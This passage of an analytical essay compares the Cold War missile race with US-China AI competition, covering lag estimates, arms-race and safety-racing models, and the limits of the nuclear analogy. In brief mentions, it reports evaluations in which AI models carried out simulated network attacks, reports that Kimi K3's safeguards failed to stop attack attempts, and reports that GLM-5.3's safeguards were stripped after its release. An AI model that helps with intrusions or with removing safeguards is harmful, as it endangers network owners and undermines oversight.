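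Soviet spending is much harder to measure, partly because converting roubles into dollars involves a lot of guesswork. In 1976 the CIA roughly doubled its estimate of the share of Soviet output that went to defence. The Correlates of War project, an academic dataset, estimates Soviet spending at about $16 billion in 1950, $37 billion in 1960 and more than $70 billion in 1970. By these estimates, the two countries were far closer in spending than in numbers of warheads.

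Most American warheads were for battlefields, air defence, attacks on submarines and similar tasks, rather than for intercontinental missiles or bombers. Norris and Cochran count about 3,100 warheads on those missiles and bombers at the end of 1960, excluding spare bombs, while Gartner counts about 7,000.

*The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (Norris, 2013) reports that Lieutenant General James Gavin, the Army's research chief, told Congress in 1956 and 1957 that the Army needed 151,000 nuclear weapons, including 106,000 for the battlefield. He expected a typical field army to use 423 in a day of heavy fighting. Gavin was planning to fight the Soviet army. He cannot have been trying to match the Soviet arsenal, which had only a few hundred warheads of any kind at the time. The Naval History and Heritage Command likewise attributes Eisenhower's reliance on nuclear weapons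 partly to his wish to avoid another costly land war like Korea.

### Richardson's model

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and pacifist, worked out the best-known mathematical model of an arms race between the world wars. He assumed that a country adds arms in response to its rival's arms and to its own grievances, meaning any hostility or ambition that would make it arm even against a disarmed rival. The cost of the arms it already has holds it back. If *x* and *y* are the two countries' forces, then:

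change in *x* = *k* × *y* − *a* × *x* + *g*

change in *y* = *k* × *x* − *a* × *y* + *g*

Here *k* is the strength of the reaction, *a* is the burden of cost and *g* is grievance. Richardson let each country have its own values, but equal values make the arithmetic easier. The forces stop changing when the right-hand sides are zero. If *k* is 0.5, *a* is 1 and *g* is 10, each country aims for 10 more than half its rival's force, and both settle at 20.

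Suppose that country A believes B's force is three times its real size. A then wants 1.5 times B's real force plus 10, while B, which sees A correctly, still wants half of A's force plus 10. The forces settle at 100 for A and 60 for B. B now has three times as much as before because it is reacting to weapons that A built in error.

| How many times too large A thinks B's force is | A's force | B's force |
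|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 40 | 30 |
| 3 | 100 | 60 |
| 3.5 | 220 | 120 |
| 4 or more | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

The damage rises much faster than the error because each country's reaction feeds the other's. The forces settle only if the product of the two reactions is less than the product of the two costs. With a threefold error, the product of the reactions is 0.75 and that of the costs is 1. With a fourfold error, both products are 1, and cost can no longer stop the growth.

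### Where the model fails as history

Richardson tested his equations on the spending of the two European alliances between 1909 and 1913. They fitted that spending very well, but they fit the Cold War badly. The earlier period was short, and both sides were buying much the same kinds of weapons.

In early 1960, even the lowest American forecast of Soviet launchers for mid-1961 was about 35 times too high. With the values used above, an error of that size would have led to unlimited growth on both sides, but the American ICBM force stopped at 1,054 launchers. Assuming a weaker reaction could prevent the unlimited growth, but that reaction would also have to account for the large American build-up in the 1950s, when the real Soviet forces were small.

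In the model, a country also disarms when it discovers it has exaggerated the threat. If A had 100 weapons when it learned that B had only 60, it would want only 40, and both countries would drift back towards 20. The United States learned in 1961 that it had exaggerated the Soviet missile threat, but it then built several hundred more missiles of its own. Its warhead stockpile did shrink after 1967, but the Soviet stockpile was growing rapidly then, which in the model should have made the US stockpile grow.

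The equations treat each country as a single buyer of a single kind of weapon. They leave out the years between ordering a missile and deploying it, as well as the influence of generals, manufacturers and elections. They are also difficult to test, because two arsenals that grew at the same time for purely domestic reasons would look much like two that grew in response to each other. A single decision is a better test when historians know what officials believed and what alternatives they had.

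### A thousand Minutemen

Kennedy inherited a plan for roughly 540 Minuteman missiles. In March 1961 he raised the number to 600 and doubled factory capacity. The planned force grew to 800 in the January 1962 budget and to 950 a year later. McNamara fixed it at 1,000 in late 1964, after considering as many as 1,200. The thousandth missile became operational on 21 April 1967, according to Norris and Cochran. By then the Air Force had spread the missiles over six areas in the north-central United States, according to the National Park Service's *Backbone of the US Nuclear Arsenal*. Another 54 launchers held Titan II, a larger, liquid-fueled missile.

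The increase to 800 came after the missile gap had disappeared. In September 1961 the intelligence agencies cut their forecast of the Soviet ICBM force in mid-1963 by half or more, yet within four months the Kennedy administration raised its own plans by a third. A government simply reacting to its rival's forces would have reduced its plans or at least left them alone.

### Action and reaction

McNamara explained the build-up in a speech in San Francisco in September 1967. He said the two countries influenced each other's plans, and either could respond even to an action the other only might take. In 1961 the Soviet Union had few missiles but could have built many, so the United States had insured itself against a large Soviet force. He admitted that with better information about Soviet plans, the United States would not have needed so many weapons.

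George Rathjens, a chemist who had worked on weapons policy in the Pentagon, developed the same idea in *The Dynamics of the Arms Race* (1969). He argued that uncertainty makes each side react too strongly and too early. A new missile takes years to build, so planners must respond to what the opponent may have by then. They prepare for the worst case, and the opponent sees the result and does the same.

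This version of action and reaction can explain why the American programme grew while the estimates fell, because the Soviet Union could still have built missiles quickly. But a government can use possible Soviet missiles to justify almost any number of its own. McNamara was also using the speech to argue against a large missile-defence system, which he thought would set off another round of building, so it suited him to present the earlier rounds as mutual reactions.

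McNamara could have insured against a Soviet build-up without finishing 1,000 missiles. He asked Congress for money every year, so he could have stopped ordering missiles at the end of 1963, when the United States had more than seven times as many ICBMs as the Soviet Union. He could then have kept the enlarged factories ready and relied on satellites to detect any new Soviet silos during construction.

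In McNamara's defence, the Soviet Union did eventually build the force he had feared, and passed the American total in 1970. It may have done so partly because of Minuteman, which was meant to guard against such a force. In 1967 McNamara described the Soviet build-up as partly a reaction to the American one.

### Services, companies and Congress

Desmond Ball, an Australian strategy scholar, made the fullest study of the Kennedy missile programme in *Politics and Force Levels* (University of California Press, 1980). He concluded that the number of missiles came mainly from political bargaining, not from any analysis of what the United States needed.

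Proposals for the size of the Minuteman force varied widely. General Power, the head of the Strategic Air Command, wanted 10,000 missiles and is known to have suggested that number to Kennedy, according to Norris. Some of Kennedy's White House advisers thought about 450 would be enough. The journalist David Halberstam tells a story in *The Best and the Brightest* (1972) in which Kennedy asked McNamara why he was requesting 950 if the advisers were right. McNamara replied that it was the smallest number he could take to Congress without getting murdered.

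The story is second-hand, but it fits McNamara's situation. He was cancelling or cutting back several Air Force projects, including the B-70 bomber and the Skybolt missile, and he needed something to offer the Air Force and its supporters in Congress. Kennedy had also campaigned on the missile gap, so his administration would have had trouble explaining why it was building no more missiles than Eisenhower had planned.

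Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, who had worked in McNamara's office of systems analysis, estimated in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971) that 400 one-megaton warheads reaching their targets would kill about 30% of the Soviet population and destroy 76% of Soviet industry. Doubling the number to 800 would raise the deaths to 39% but the industrial damage only to 77%. One could defend 1,000 Minuteman missiles by assuming that many would fail or be lost in an attack, and requiring the rest to be able to destroy the Soviet Union without help from submarines or bombers. But officials had decided on most of these missiles before they adopted this standard.

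Norris calls all such force levels arbitrary, large or small. He gives three reasons for the growth of the American arsenal: rivalry between the services, a belief that better technology would bring lasting security, and an exaggerated idea of how much readiness was needed to deter an attack. He also thinks that the Soviet Union eventually matched each American advance and that this drove the Americans to look for another.

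In *Why We Buy the Weapons We Do* (1973), the political scientist James Kurth noticed that when a large aerospace production line was running out of work, the government usually gave it a new contract for a similar weapon. Boeing delivered its last B-52 bomber in October 1962, the same month that the Minuteman missile, which it also assembled, first went on alert. Kurth's idea may help explain why production lines rarely closed. It explains much less about why the government ordered 1,000 missiles rather than 600, since either order would have kept Boeing busy for years.

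York was the Pentagon's head of research when the Minuteman programme began. In *Race to Oblivion* (1970) he blamed the build-up on what he called technological exuberance. He argued that American decisions set the pace for most steps in the race because the United States was richer and had more advanced technology. In his view, many of these decisions were unnecessary.

Domestic politics explains the size of the Minuteman force better than the actual Soviet missile force does, but the close arrival still mattered. Because the R-7 flew first, Americans found a large Soviet lead believable. That belief gave Kennedy an election issue and the Air Force a stronger case before Congress. By the time the evidence changed, the promises and production contracts were already in place.

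### Why the Soviet build-up came later

The largest Soviet increase came between the end of 1966 and the end of 1970, when the number of ICBM launchers rose from 333 to 1,361, according to Norris and Cochran. The total more than doubled in 1967 alone. The United States added only 50 launchers over the same four years.

*Innovation and the Arms Race* (1988), by the political scientist Matthew Evangelista, offers one reason for the delay. It compares how the two countries developed battlefield nuclear weapons. Evangelista found that new weapons in the United States usually began with mid-ranking scientists and officers, who built support among colleagues, promoted the idea to politicians, and waited for an outside threat to give them an opening. In the Soviet Union, secrecy and central planning stifled such initiatives. Little happened until top leaders decided to respond to a foreign development,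 and they could then order mass production.

His account fits the timing of the later missiles better than that of the R-7. Soviet leaders ordered the R-7 before any American ICBM existed, although they knew American bombers could already reach them. In April 1962 they ordered the R-36, a heavy missile, and in March 1963 the UR-100, a light one that industry could produce in large numbers. Both went into service in silos in 1966 and 1967.

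The Soviet Union ordered the R-36 missile six months before the Cuban missile crisis, to which many writers attribute the Soviet build-up. By then Khrushchev knew about the American build-up, and Gilpatric had exposed the weakness of the Soviet force. The humiliation of the crisis probably did strengthen the case for more missiles. In a frequently repeated story, the Soviet diplomat Vasily Kuznetsov told the American negotiator John McCloy afterwards that the Americans would never be able to do this to the Soviet Union again. Khrushchev's successors, who removed him in October 1964, were more willing than he had been to pay for a large force.

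The Soviet Union kept adding launchers after it had caught up with the United States. By 1973 it had 1,587, although the American number had not changed since 1967. Soviet leaders may still have been responding to the United States, which at the end of 1970 had about twice as many warheads on its long-range forces and was starting to put several on each missile. Some of the new Soviet missiles were also meant for use against Europe or China. But American restraint in launchers did not quickly lead to Soviet restraint. Over the longer run, the two countries built similar numbers of warheads. *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013* (Kristensen and Norris, 2013) estimates that the United States has built more than 66,500 since 1945, and the Soviet Union and Russia about 55,000.

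### Whether a longer lag would have slowed the race

The bomber race gives some idea of what might have happened with a longer lag. The United States was far ahead throughout the 1950s and still bought more than 2,000 B-47s and several hundred B-52s. Fear of a bomber gap helped justify some of the later purchases, but most of the B-47s came before it. The Soviet Union never had more than about 170 long-range bombers in the 1960s. It had fallen so far behind in bombers that it put its money into missiles, which gave it a better chance of threatening the United States.

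A long American lead in ICBMs might therefore have changed which weapons the Soviet Union built without much reducing their number. Soviet leaders had no good alternative to missiles, and they expanded their force fastest after falling several years behind in deployment. A lag of six or eight years probably wouldn't have made them feel safer.

The United States would probably have spent less on missiles if the lag had been longer. Without the fear that the Soviet Union was about to deploy first, the Air Force might have built fewer of the roughly 180 liquid-fuelled launchers it retired by 1965, or waited for Minuteman. Kennedy might also have accepted a force closer to the 450 or 600 Minutemen that would otherwise have seemed reasonable, 400 to 550 fewer than were built.

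A longer Soviet lag would have made much less difference to the American warhead stockpile. Between 1955 and 1960 the United States added about 16,000 warheads and the Soviet Union about 1,400. Few of the American warheads were for ICBMs, and the services wanted them for wars they expected to fight in Europe, in Asia and at sea. The U.S. Army would still have asked for its battlefield weapons unless the longer lag had also made the Soviet army look less dangerous.

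## What carries over to competition in AI

Government and independent testers put the best Chinese AI models of 2026 about four to eight months behind the best American ones. The first American satellite trailed the first Soviet one by a similar interval. AI has no single milestone like a first orbit, so testers estimate the gap by giving models sets of tasks, called benchmarks, and working out how long ago the leader had a model that scored as well.

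### How far apart the developers are

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks into a single index. From 2023 to about the end of 2025, every model at the top of the index was American, and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with gaps of four to fourteen months.

The institute also compares open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed ones, which stay on servers the developer controls. Most of the leading open models are Chinese. According to Epoch AI, open models have lagged closed ones by an average of four months, or eight points, since January 2026. But Epoch AI also estimates that the top score has been rising by 14 points a year, and at that rate an eight-point gap is about seven months of progress rather than four.

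The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's testing body, uses a method from exam scoring. It estimates an ability *θ* for each model and a difficulty *δ* for each task, and assumes that the chance of success is 1/(1 + e^(*δ* − *θ*)). In April 2026, CAISI used this method to place DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open model, eight months behind (CAISI, 2026). The estimates imply that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model would solve half the time.

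DeepSeek's own choice of benchmarks had suggested a lag of only two months. CAISI committed to its list of tests in advance and included some that developers could not have seen. On one set of mathematics problems, DeepSeek's model scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On a private test of rewriting programs in another language, they scored 44% and 78%.

The lag also depends on the subject. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a Chinese model from June matched an American one from the previous December overall, but in hacking it matched one from February. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic, quotes a finding from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which measured only hacking, that leading open models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. The gap was somewhat longer on tasks that required a series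 of steps.

| Tester | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, 2023–2025 | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five subjects | 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, all subjects | 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, hacking only | 4 months |
| UK AISI | Two leading open models, 70 narrow hacking tests | 4 to 7 months |

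Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports a different kind of figure from Bloomberg Intelligence. The figure compares scores of 81.1 and 83.4 on one benchmark and does not measure a lag in time. Two models can both score well on a fairly easy test and still differ widely on harder work.

American AI companies are much closer to one another in capability than to their Chinese rivals. Between 5 February and 5 March 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each released a model that scored between 155 and 157 on Epoch AI's index. At the index's usual rate of increase, that range represents about five weeks of progress. The best Chinese model of that winter scored 148. The closest parallel in AI to the near-simultaneous arrivals of the 1950s is therefore a race between companies in the same country.

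The Chinese lag may be growing again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests the lag could reach nine months, because the American government has tightened its rules on renting chips abroad and American companies have made distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) harder. This is a trade publication's estimate and is less reliable than the test results.

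### DeepSeek's "Sputnik moment"

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in steps before answering. A week later the American chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a day. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment".

R1 resembled Explorer 1, the American satellite that followed Sputnik, in that it was not the first of its kind. It scored 139 on the Epoch index, between two earlier OpenAI models, o1-mini of September 2024 (137) and o1 of December 2024 (143).

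R1 shocked investors mainly because it seemed so cheap. DeepSeek had estimated the final training run of R1's base model at about $5.6 million, and many people took this for the full cost of catching up, although it excluded earlier research and experiments. People had drawn similarly broad conclusions from Sputnik's weight. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) describes R1 as more cost-effective than similar American models, but NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's models lagged on cost as well as performance. The claim that DeepSeek's models were cheaper was easier to defend by 2026, when DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

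Like Sputnik, R1 also arrived after much of the spending that people later linked to it had begun. On 21 January, six days before Nvidia's shares fell, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres.

The alarm returned in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. The next day, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi had beaten the top American models at building the visible parts of websites. A week later, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) published their first hacking tests. Kimi completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, while the best American models completed 28.5. In another test, the American models achieved the most serious kind of break-in on about 20 of 41 tasks, and Kimi achieved it on none. The Korea Times reported that Kimi fell from third on a general ranking in July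 to ninth by mid-September.

Outsiders corrected this claim in days, whereas the belief in a missile gap lasted about four years. CAISI could download DeepSeek's and Z.ai's models and run them on its own machines, but outsiders had no way to get an R-7 and test it.

### Who uses the race with China

The missile gap helped the Air Force ask for missiles and helped Kennedy run for president. Critics of the AI industry think companies now use China in much the same way. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces three ideas that spread among American officials after OpenAI released ChatGPT: that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system at least as capable as people at most mental work, was close; that it would arrive suddenly; and that whoever built it first would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let them impose their will on all rivals.

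There is good evidence that companies and investors use the argument that AI rules would help China gain superiority. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, reports that Leading the Future, a campaign fund that makes this argument, raised more than $125 million in a year. Its supporters include OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. In May 2026 President Trump postponed an order that would have set up voluntary government reviews of new models, saying that the United States was leading China and he did not want to get in the way. He signed a weaker version in June.

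Anthropic uses China to argue for more government action. In May it urged the United States to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by tightening controls on chip exports and stopping distillation. It may well believe this, but it would also benefit commercially if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips.

People with a stake in an estimate of a rival can still be right. In 1961 the State Department, which bought no missiles, overestimated the Soviet force more than the CIA did. Tests by CAISI and UK AISI, which do not sell models, confirm that China is close behind in AI. But the missile gap was a claim that the Soviet Union was ahead or soon would be, while the best evidence on AI shows the United States ahead. A lead of only a few months is not, without further argument, a reason to drop safety rules.

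That argument usually depends on the leader gaining a decisive advantage, which the lag measurements cannot test. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) argues that the competition is not a race and is not worth running. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that AI development has no finish line and that rivals can copy each advance, and it notes that the American atomic monopoly lasted only four years. The writer Dan Wang, whom the Lowy Institute quotes, also doubts decisive advantage, but he is not sceptical of AI itself. History supports these writers, though none of the earlier technologies could speed up research into its own successor, as AI may.

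### The best model and the widest use

The Soviet Union flew an ICBM first, but the United States soon deployed far more. Several writers expect something similar in AI, with the advantage going to the country that uses it most widely. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, argues in *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) that it is misleading to treat AI as a contest with one finish line, as the government treated the space race, because the United States and China are taking different paths. In the earlier *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre counted at least five races, including those to innovate, to bring AI into the economy and into national security organisations, and to shape the technology that the rest of the world uses.

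A Foreign Policy article, which the Azerbaijani site Minval.az retells in Russian, begins with the missile gap and argues that Washington is again measuring the wrong thing, this time the quality of the leading models. China's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for 70% use of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and 90% by 2030. One consultancy estimated that almost half of Chinese industrial firms were using specialised models or agents by mid-2025. Chinese factories installed 354,000 industrial robots in a year, more than the rest of the world combined.

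These figures show great effort but do not yet show a large advantage. The article says it is unclear what the 70% target would measure. In one of its examples, a factory saved a little over $140,000 a year by using AI to improve its quality checks. Many industrial robots do not depend on advanced AI models.

The United States may also be better placed to deploy AI than this argument suggests. Running a model for millions of users takes many chips. Anthropic forecasts that with stricter export controls, the United States could have about eleven times as much computing power as China's AI sector. Anthropic was lobbying for those controls, but few people doubt that the American supply is much larger.

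An expert quoted in The Cipher Brief thinks a three-month lead in AI could quickly disappear for military purposes if the other side put its models to work faster. That is plausible for logistics or planning, where thousands of people have to change how they work. It is less plausible for hacking, because a small team with the only model able to break into well-defended networks could do serious damage on its own. The Soviet Union got little military benefit from testing a missile two years before it had one on alert, but an AI developer can use a new model the day training finishes.

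### Prestige

According to Barnhart, prestige depends on visibility, and public rankings now give AI a little of it. Kimi K3's early success came partly on Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Hacking and long engineering tasks matter more to governments, but few people see the results.

The US government also talks about AI in terms of national rank, as it did about space. The White House called its July 2025 plan "Winning the Race", and the plan's stated aim is global AI dominance. But prestige explains less of the spending on AI than it did of the spending on Apollo. Private companies are paying for most of AI and expect to profit, which nobody expected of Apollo. The companies may be badly wrong about the profit. Ferguson cites forecasts of $4 trillion to $9 trillion of investment over five years, and a calculation that the higher figure would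 need about $2.7 trillion of revenue a year to earn a 10% return.

### What a close race does to safety

Many researchers fear that AI developers in a close race will take risks like those of the hurried Vanguard launch in December 1957, but with worse consequences.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a simple model of this fear in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team has an ability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 1, a team thinks losing is as bad as a disaster.

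Suppose that two teams know each other's abilities and one leads by *d*. The leader wants the highest safety level, *s*, that gives the follower no reason to overtake. To overtake, the follower has to cut its own safety to just below *s* − *d*, and it would then get about *s* − *d*. If it holds back, it gets *s* × (1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The follower will hold back as long as *s* is no greater than *d*/*e*, so the leader chooses that level. The chance of disaster is then 1 − *d*/*e*, or zero if the lead is at least as large as the enmity.

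| Leader's advantage (*d*) | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 90% | 75% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 60% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% | 0% |

The table gives the chance of disaster. In this model, a near-tie is dangerous even when the rivals are only mildly hostile, while a long lead makes the race safer. But the model measures the lead, *d*, in safety given up, and nobody knows how to convert a lead of four months into that unit.

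In the model, the danger also rises as teams learn more about their own and each other's abilities. The equations give the following average chances of disaster for two teams whose abilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and a maximum.

| What the teams know | Maximum ability 1, enmity 1 | Maximum ability 0.5, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 50% |
| Only their own ability | 67% | 78% |
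| Everyone's ability | 67% | 67% |

Teams that know nothing choose a moderate level of safety. Once they can see a near-tie, both cut their safety sharply, and on average this outweighs the care a leader takes when it knows it is well ahead. But in the second column, learning about rivals can reduce the danger if teams already know their own ability. The model therefore gives only limited support for keeping progress secret. With the first column's values and no information, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 50% to 80%.

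In the model, the team with the higher score always wins the single prize, and each team chooses its level of safety only once. Any added safety also slows a team down, although in reality customers may prefer a reliable product. If Kahl and Wang are right that there is no final prize, a team loses less by coming second and has less reason to take risks.

Later models relaxed some of these assumptions. Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), studied states that trade safety against speed, and likewise found that closely matched rivals have more reason to cut corners. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Trager, in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), assumed that a small lead improves a team's chances without guaranteeing victory. They found that revealing teams' abilities makes them more careful if they are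 far apart and less careful if they are close. The harm outweighs the benefit when a small lead almost decides the race. The Anh Han and colleagues concluded in 2020 that each developer's interests conflict with what is best for everyone only at some levels of risk and for some lengths of race, so the same regulation would not suit every case.

The actions of developers and governments only partly fit the models. In its January 2026 AI strategy, the Pentagon declared that moving too slowly was now riskier than moving imperfectly, according to The Cipher Brief. In the joint British and American tests, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop attacks. Anthropic, however, gave its hacking-capable model Mythos to a limited group of organisations instead of the public, although OpenAI was close behind. Z.ai, which was behind the Americans and had strong reason to hurry,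 held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because of the model's hacking abilities. Somebody removed the model's safeguards within days of the weights' publication.

### Ferguson's case for détente

Niall Ferguson, a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution, makes the most forceful recent case for applying Cold War history to AI. In a June 2026 paper, he describes two almost unregulated races, one between a handful of companies and another, which he fears more, between the United States and China.

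He compares the present to the American atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949. Anthropic's AI model Mythos found a flaw in the OpenBSD operating system that people had missed for 27 years. It also combined several weaknesses in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to take full control of a machine. Attackers have an advantage because they need to find only one weakness, while defenders have to fix them all. Anthropic expected others to match Mythos within six to eighteen months. By that estimate, the United States would have a powerful weapon that China lacked for at least six months.

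Ferguson thinks Chinese leaders have less reason to trust American restraint than Stalin had. The American government openly seeks dominance in AI and wants an "AI-first" military, and a leading American company wants to lock in the lead. China's leaders might therefore decide to act before the United States could use its advantage. Their obvious target is Taiwan, where TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced chips. They could act without invading, by claiming the right to collect customs duties on goods entering Taiwan and leaving the United States to decide whether to resist, at a time when the war with Iran had used up many American munitions.

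He concludes that the two countries should negotiate limits now and keep models as powerful as Mythos from spreading, much as they limited the spread of nuclear weapons. Soviet leaders would not discuss limits on their missiles until they had caught up, but he argues that China should want to negotiate because it is behind and exposed. An agreement would also ease the pressure on the companies, which he thinks should stop releasing ever more powerful models to the public.

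The early Cold War supports his fear of a confrontation short of war more strongly than he says. Stalin blockaded West Berlin in June 1948, while the United States still had its nuclear monopoly, and left the Americans to choose whether to shoot first. Chinese customs inspections around Taiwan would give them a similar choice.

Ferguson's account of China's motives is weaker. Preventive action makes little sense for a follower that is only months behind and can expect to catch up, and Kimi K3 completed one simulated network attack in ten attempts within weeks of his paper. China's leaders would take such a risk over AI only if they believed that the lag was about to grow or that the United States would immediately use a brief advantage. Stricter chip controls, which Anthropic recommends for keeping the lead, could make the first belief more reasonable and so might increase the danger Ferguson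 describes.

The same years also count against his hope that weakness will make China negotiate. The Soviet Union was far more exposed in 1946 than China is now, yet it rejected the American plan for international control of atomic energy and built its own bomb. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) rejects his proposal altogether. But if the lag is four to eight months, the United States and China are already much closer to equality than the United States and the Soviet Union were in 1946, and Soviet leaders did become willing to limit their missiles once the two sides were roughly equal.

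## Where the comparison with AI fails

Ferguson is one of many writers who look to the nuclear age for guidance on AI. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025), a peace researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 works that do this. She sorted them by problem: how governments first tried to control a new technology, how it changes the security of rival states, which international bodies and treaties might govern it, and how a single country should regulate its safety.

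Most of these works list similar differences: AI is software, it changes fast, private firms lead its development, and nothing like Hiroshima has convinced governments of the danger. Hatz thinks people can still learn from the comparison. They can borrow its vocabulary of deterrence and stability, and point out that governments once seriously discussed handing all dangerous nuclear work to an international body. They can also learn from the differences by working out which nuclear policies would fail for AI and why. Many writers have considered an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check nuclear materials. Most saw that inspectors would struggle to track software in the same way, and several turned to computer chips as something inspectors could track.

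This is a fair defence, but her sample favours it. She included only works that draw on nuclear history for insights about AI, so a writer who thought that history held no lessons was unlikely to be included. Although her review is good evidence of how people use the comparison, it is therefore weak evidence of how often the comparison misleads them.

### Nothing to count

In 1961, American analysts disproved the missile gap by counting Soviet launch sites. AI has no comparable unit to count. A developer can run a trained model as one copy or a million, depending on how many chips it has, and the same model can write advertisements or look for flaws in a power company's software. Better intelligence is therefore less likely to correct exaggerated fears about AI. The American and Soviet missile treaties of the 1970s are also a poor template, since they limited launchers, which each side could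 count from space. Because AI has uses across the whole economy, the scholars in Hatz's review mostly decline to call the competition over it an arms race.

Defenders of the analogy usually reply that governments can count chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) likens advanced AI chips to the uranium and plutonium in a bomb. Very few factories can make the best chips, so a government could plausibly track most of those chips. But one study in Hatz's review points out that chips are not radioactive, which makes hidden ones harder to find.

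Chip counts also show only how much AI a country could train or run. Treating that as a forecast would repeat the mistake many people made with the 1957 figure of 500 Soviet missiles.

Governments built the bombs and missiles, but private firms build most AI. These firms have strong commercial motives and move faster than governments can regulate them, according to Minval Politika's *Foreign Affairs*, a Russian summary of an article from that magazine. Khrushchev could end the Cuban crisis by ordering his own missiles home, but an American or Chinese leader who promised restraint in AI would first need the power to make companies comply. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, therefore think that governing AI at home is more urgent than designing international frameworks. State control would not guarantee safety, though, because governments had nuclear accidents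 even when they controlled everything, as Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Companies Could Learn Safety Lessons from the History of Nuclear Weapons* points out.

In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. She thinks earlier critics neglected three parts of the comparison: who has the authority to act, what safety involves, and the use of the Manhattan Project as a model. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone. The head of an AI company can make a similarly personal decision to release a model, but the harm would come later, when other people misused it. No nuclear decision resembles giving the public a powerful tool that anyone can improve. Gibbons still finds the analogy useful as a warning against leaving such decisions to one person, an arrangement that many Americans also dislike for nuclear weapons.

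Company heads may already have less freedom than this comparison implies. A September 2026 Hindustan Times column, *Will the AI frenzy add up to anything?*, says the American government has reviewed proposed AI releases since June and intervened heavily in two of them.

The Manhattan Project is an awkward model for a race. The United States began it because it feared a German bomb, but German officials had concluded by 1942 that they could not build one in time to affect the war. Even so, a congressional commission on China recommended a similar programme in 2024 to acquire AGI, and in February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

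### Stolen plans and stolen models

Fuchs gave the Soviet Union descriptions of bombs, but Soviet engineers still had to build reactors and make plutonium before they could use his description of the fission bomb. A spy who copies an AI model's weights, the numbers that training produces, steals the finished product. He still needs chips to run it, but far fewer than its developer needed to train it. According to the Hindustan Times column, hardware that can run an advanced Chinese model currently costs $300,000, and the price is likely to fall.

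The Cold War record suggests that a follower needs years of industrial work to turn a secret into a weapon. That record is a poor guide to AI because AI models can be copied, which probably makes near-ties more common. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) describe a scale of computer security on which a company at level 5 could hold off the best efforts of a well-resourced state. They put AI companies at level 2 or 3 and doubt that quick fixes would get them to level 4. A country could therefore find it very hard to build a large lead, because its rivals could keep stealing the leading model.

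In his 2024 essays, Situational Awareness, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner also expects theft but is more alarmed by the consequences. He warns that if China stole a model that could do AI research, it might use the model less cautiously than its American developers and overtake them.

Secrets leaked in the 1940s too. Hatz cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who studied Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project and concluded that even a laboratory as secure as Los Alamos would lose its key ideas quickly enough for rivals to stay close behind. But Ord was writing about ideas, which a rival still has to turn into a working system.

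*Nuclear Weapons Policy Taught Us How to Control Existential Technology* (Maness, 2026) defends the comparison more broadly. Rob Maness, a retired colonel who once worked on nuclear plans, concedes that people can copy models and that AI has no equivalent of plutonium, but he still thinks the lessons of deterrence, arms control and non-proliferation carry over. He is least convincing about non-proliferation, because it has depended heavily on controlling materials, for example by intercepting uranium shipments, and a government cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

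### Visible buildings and hidden results

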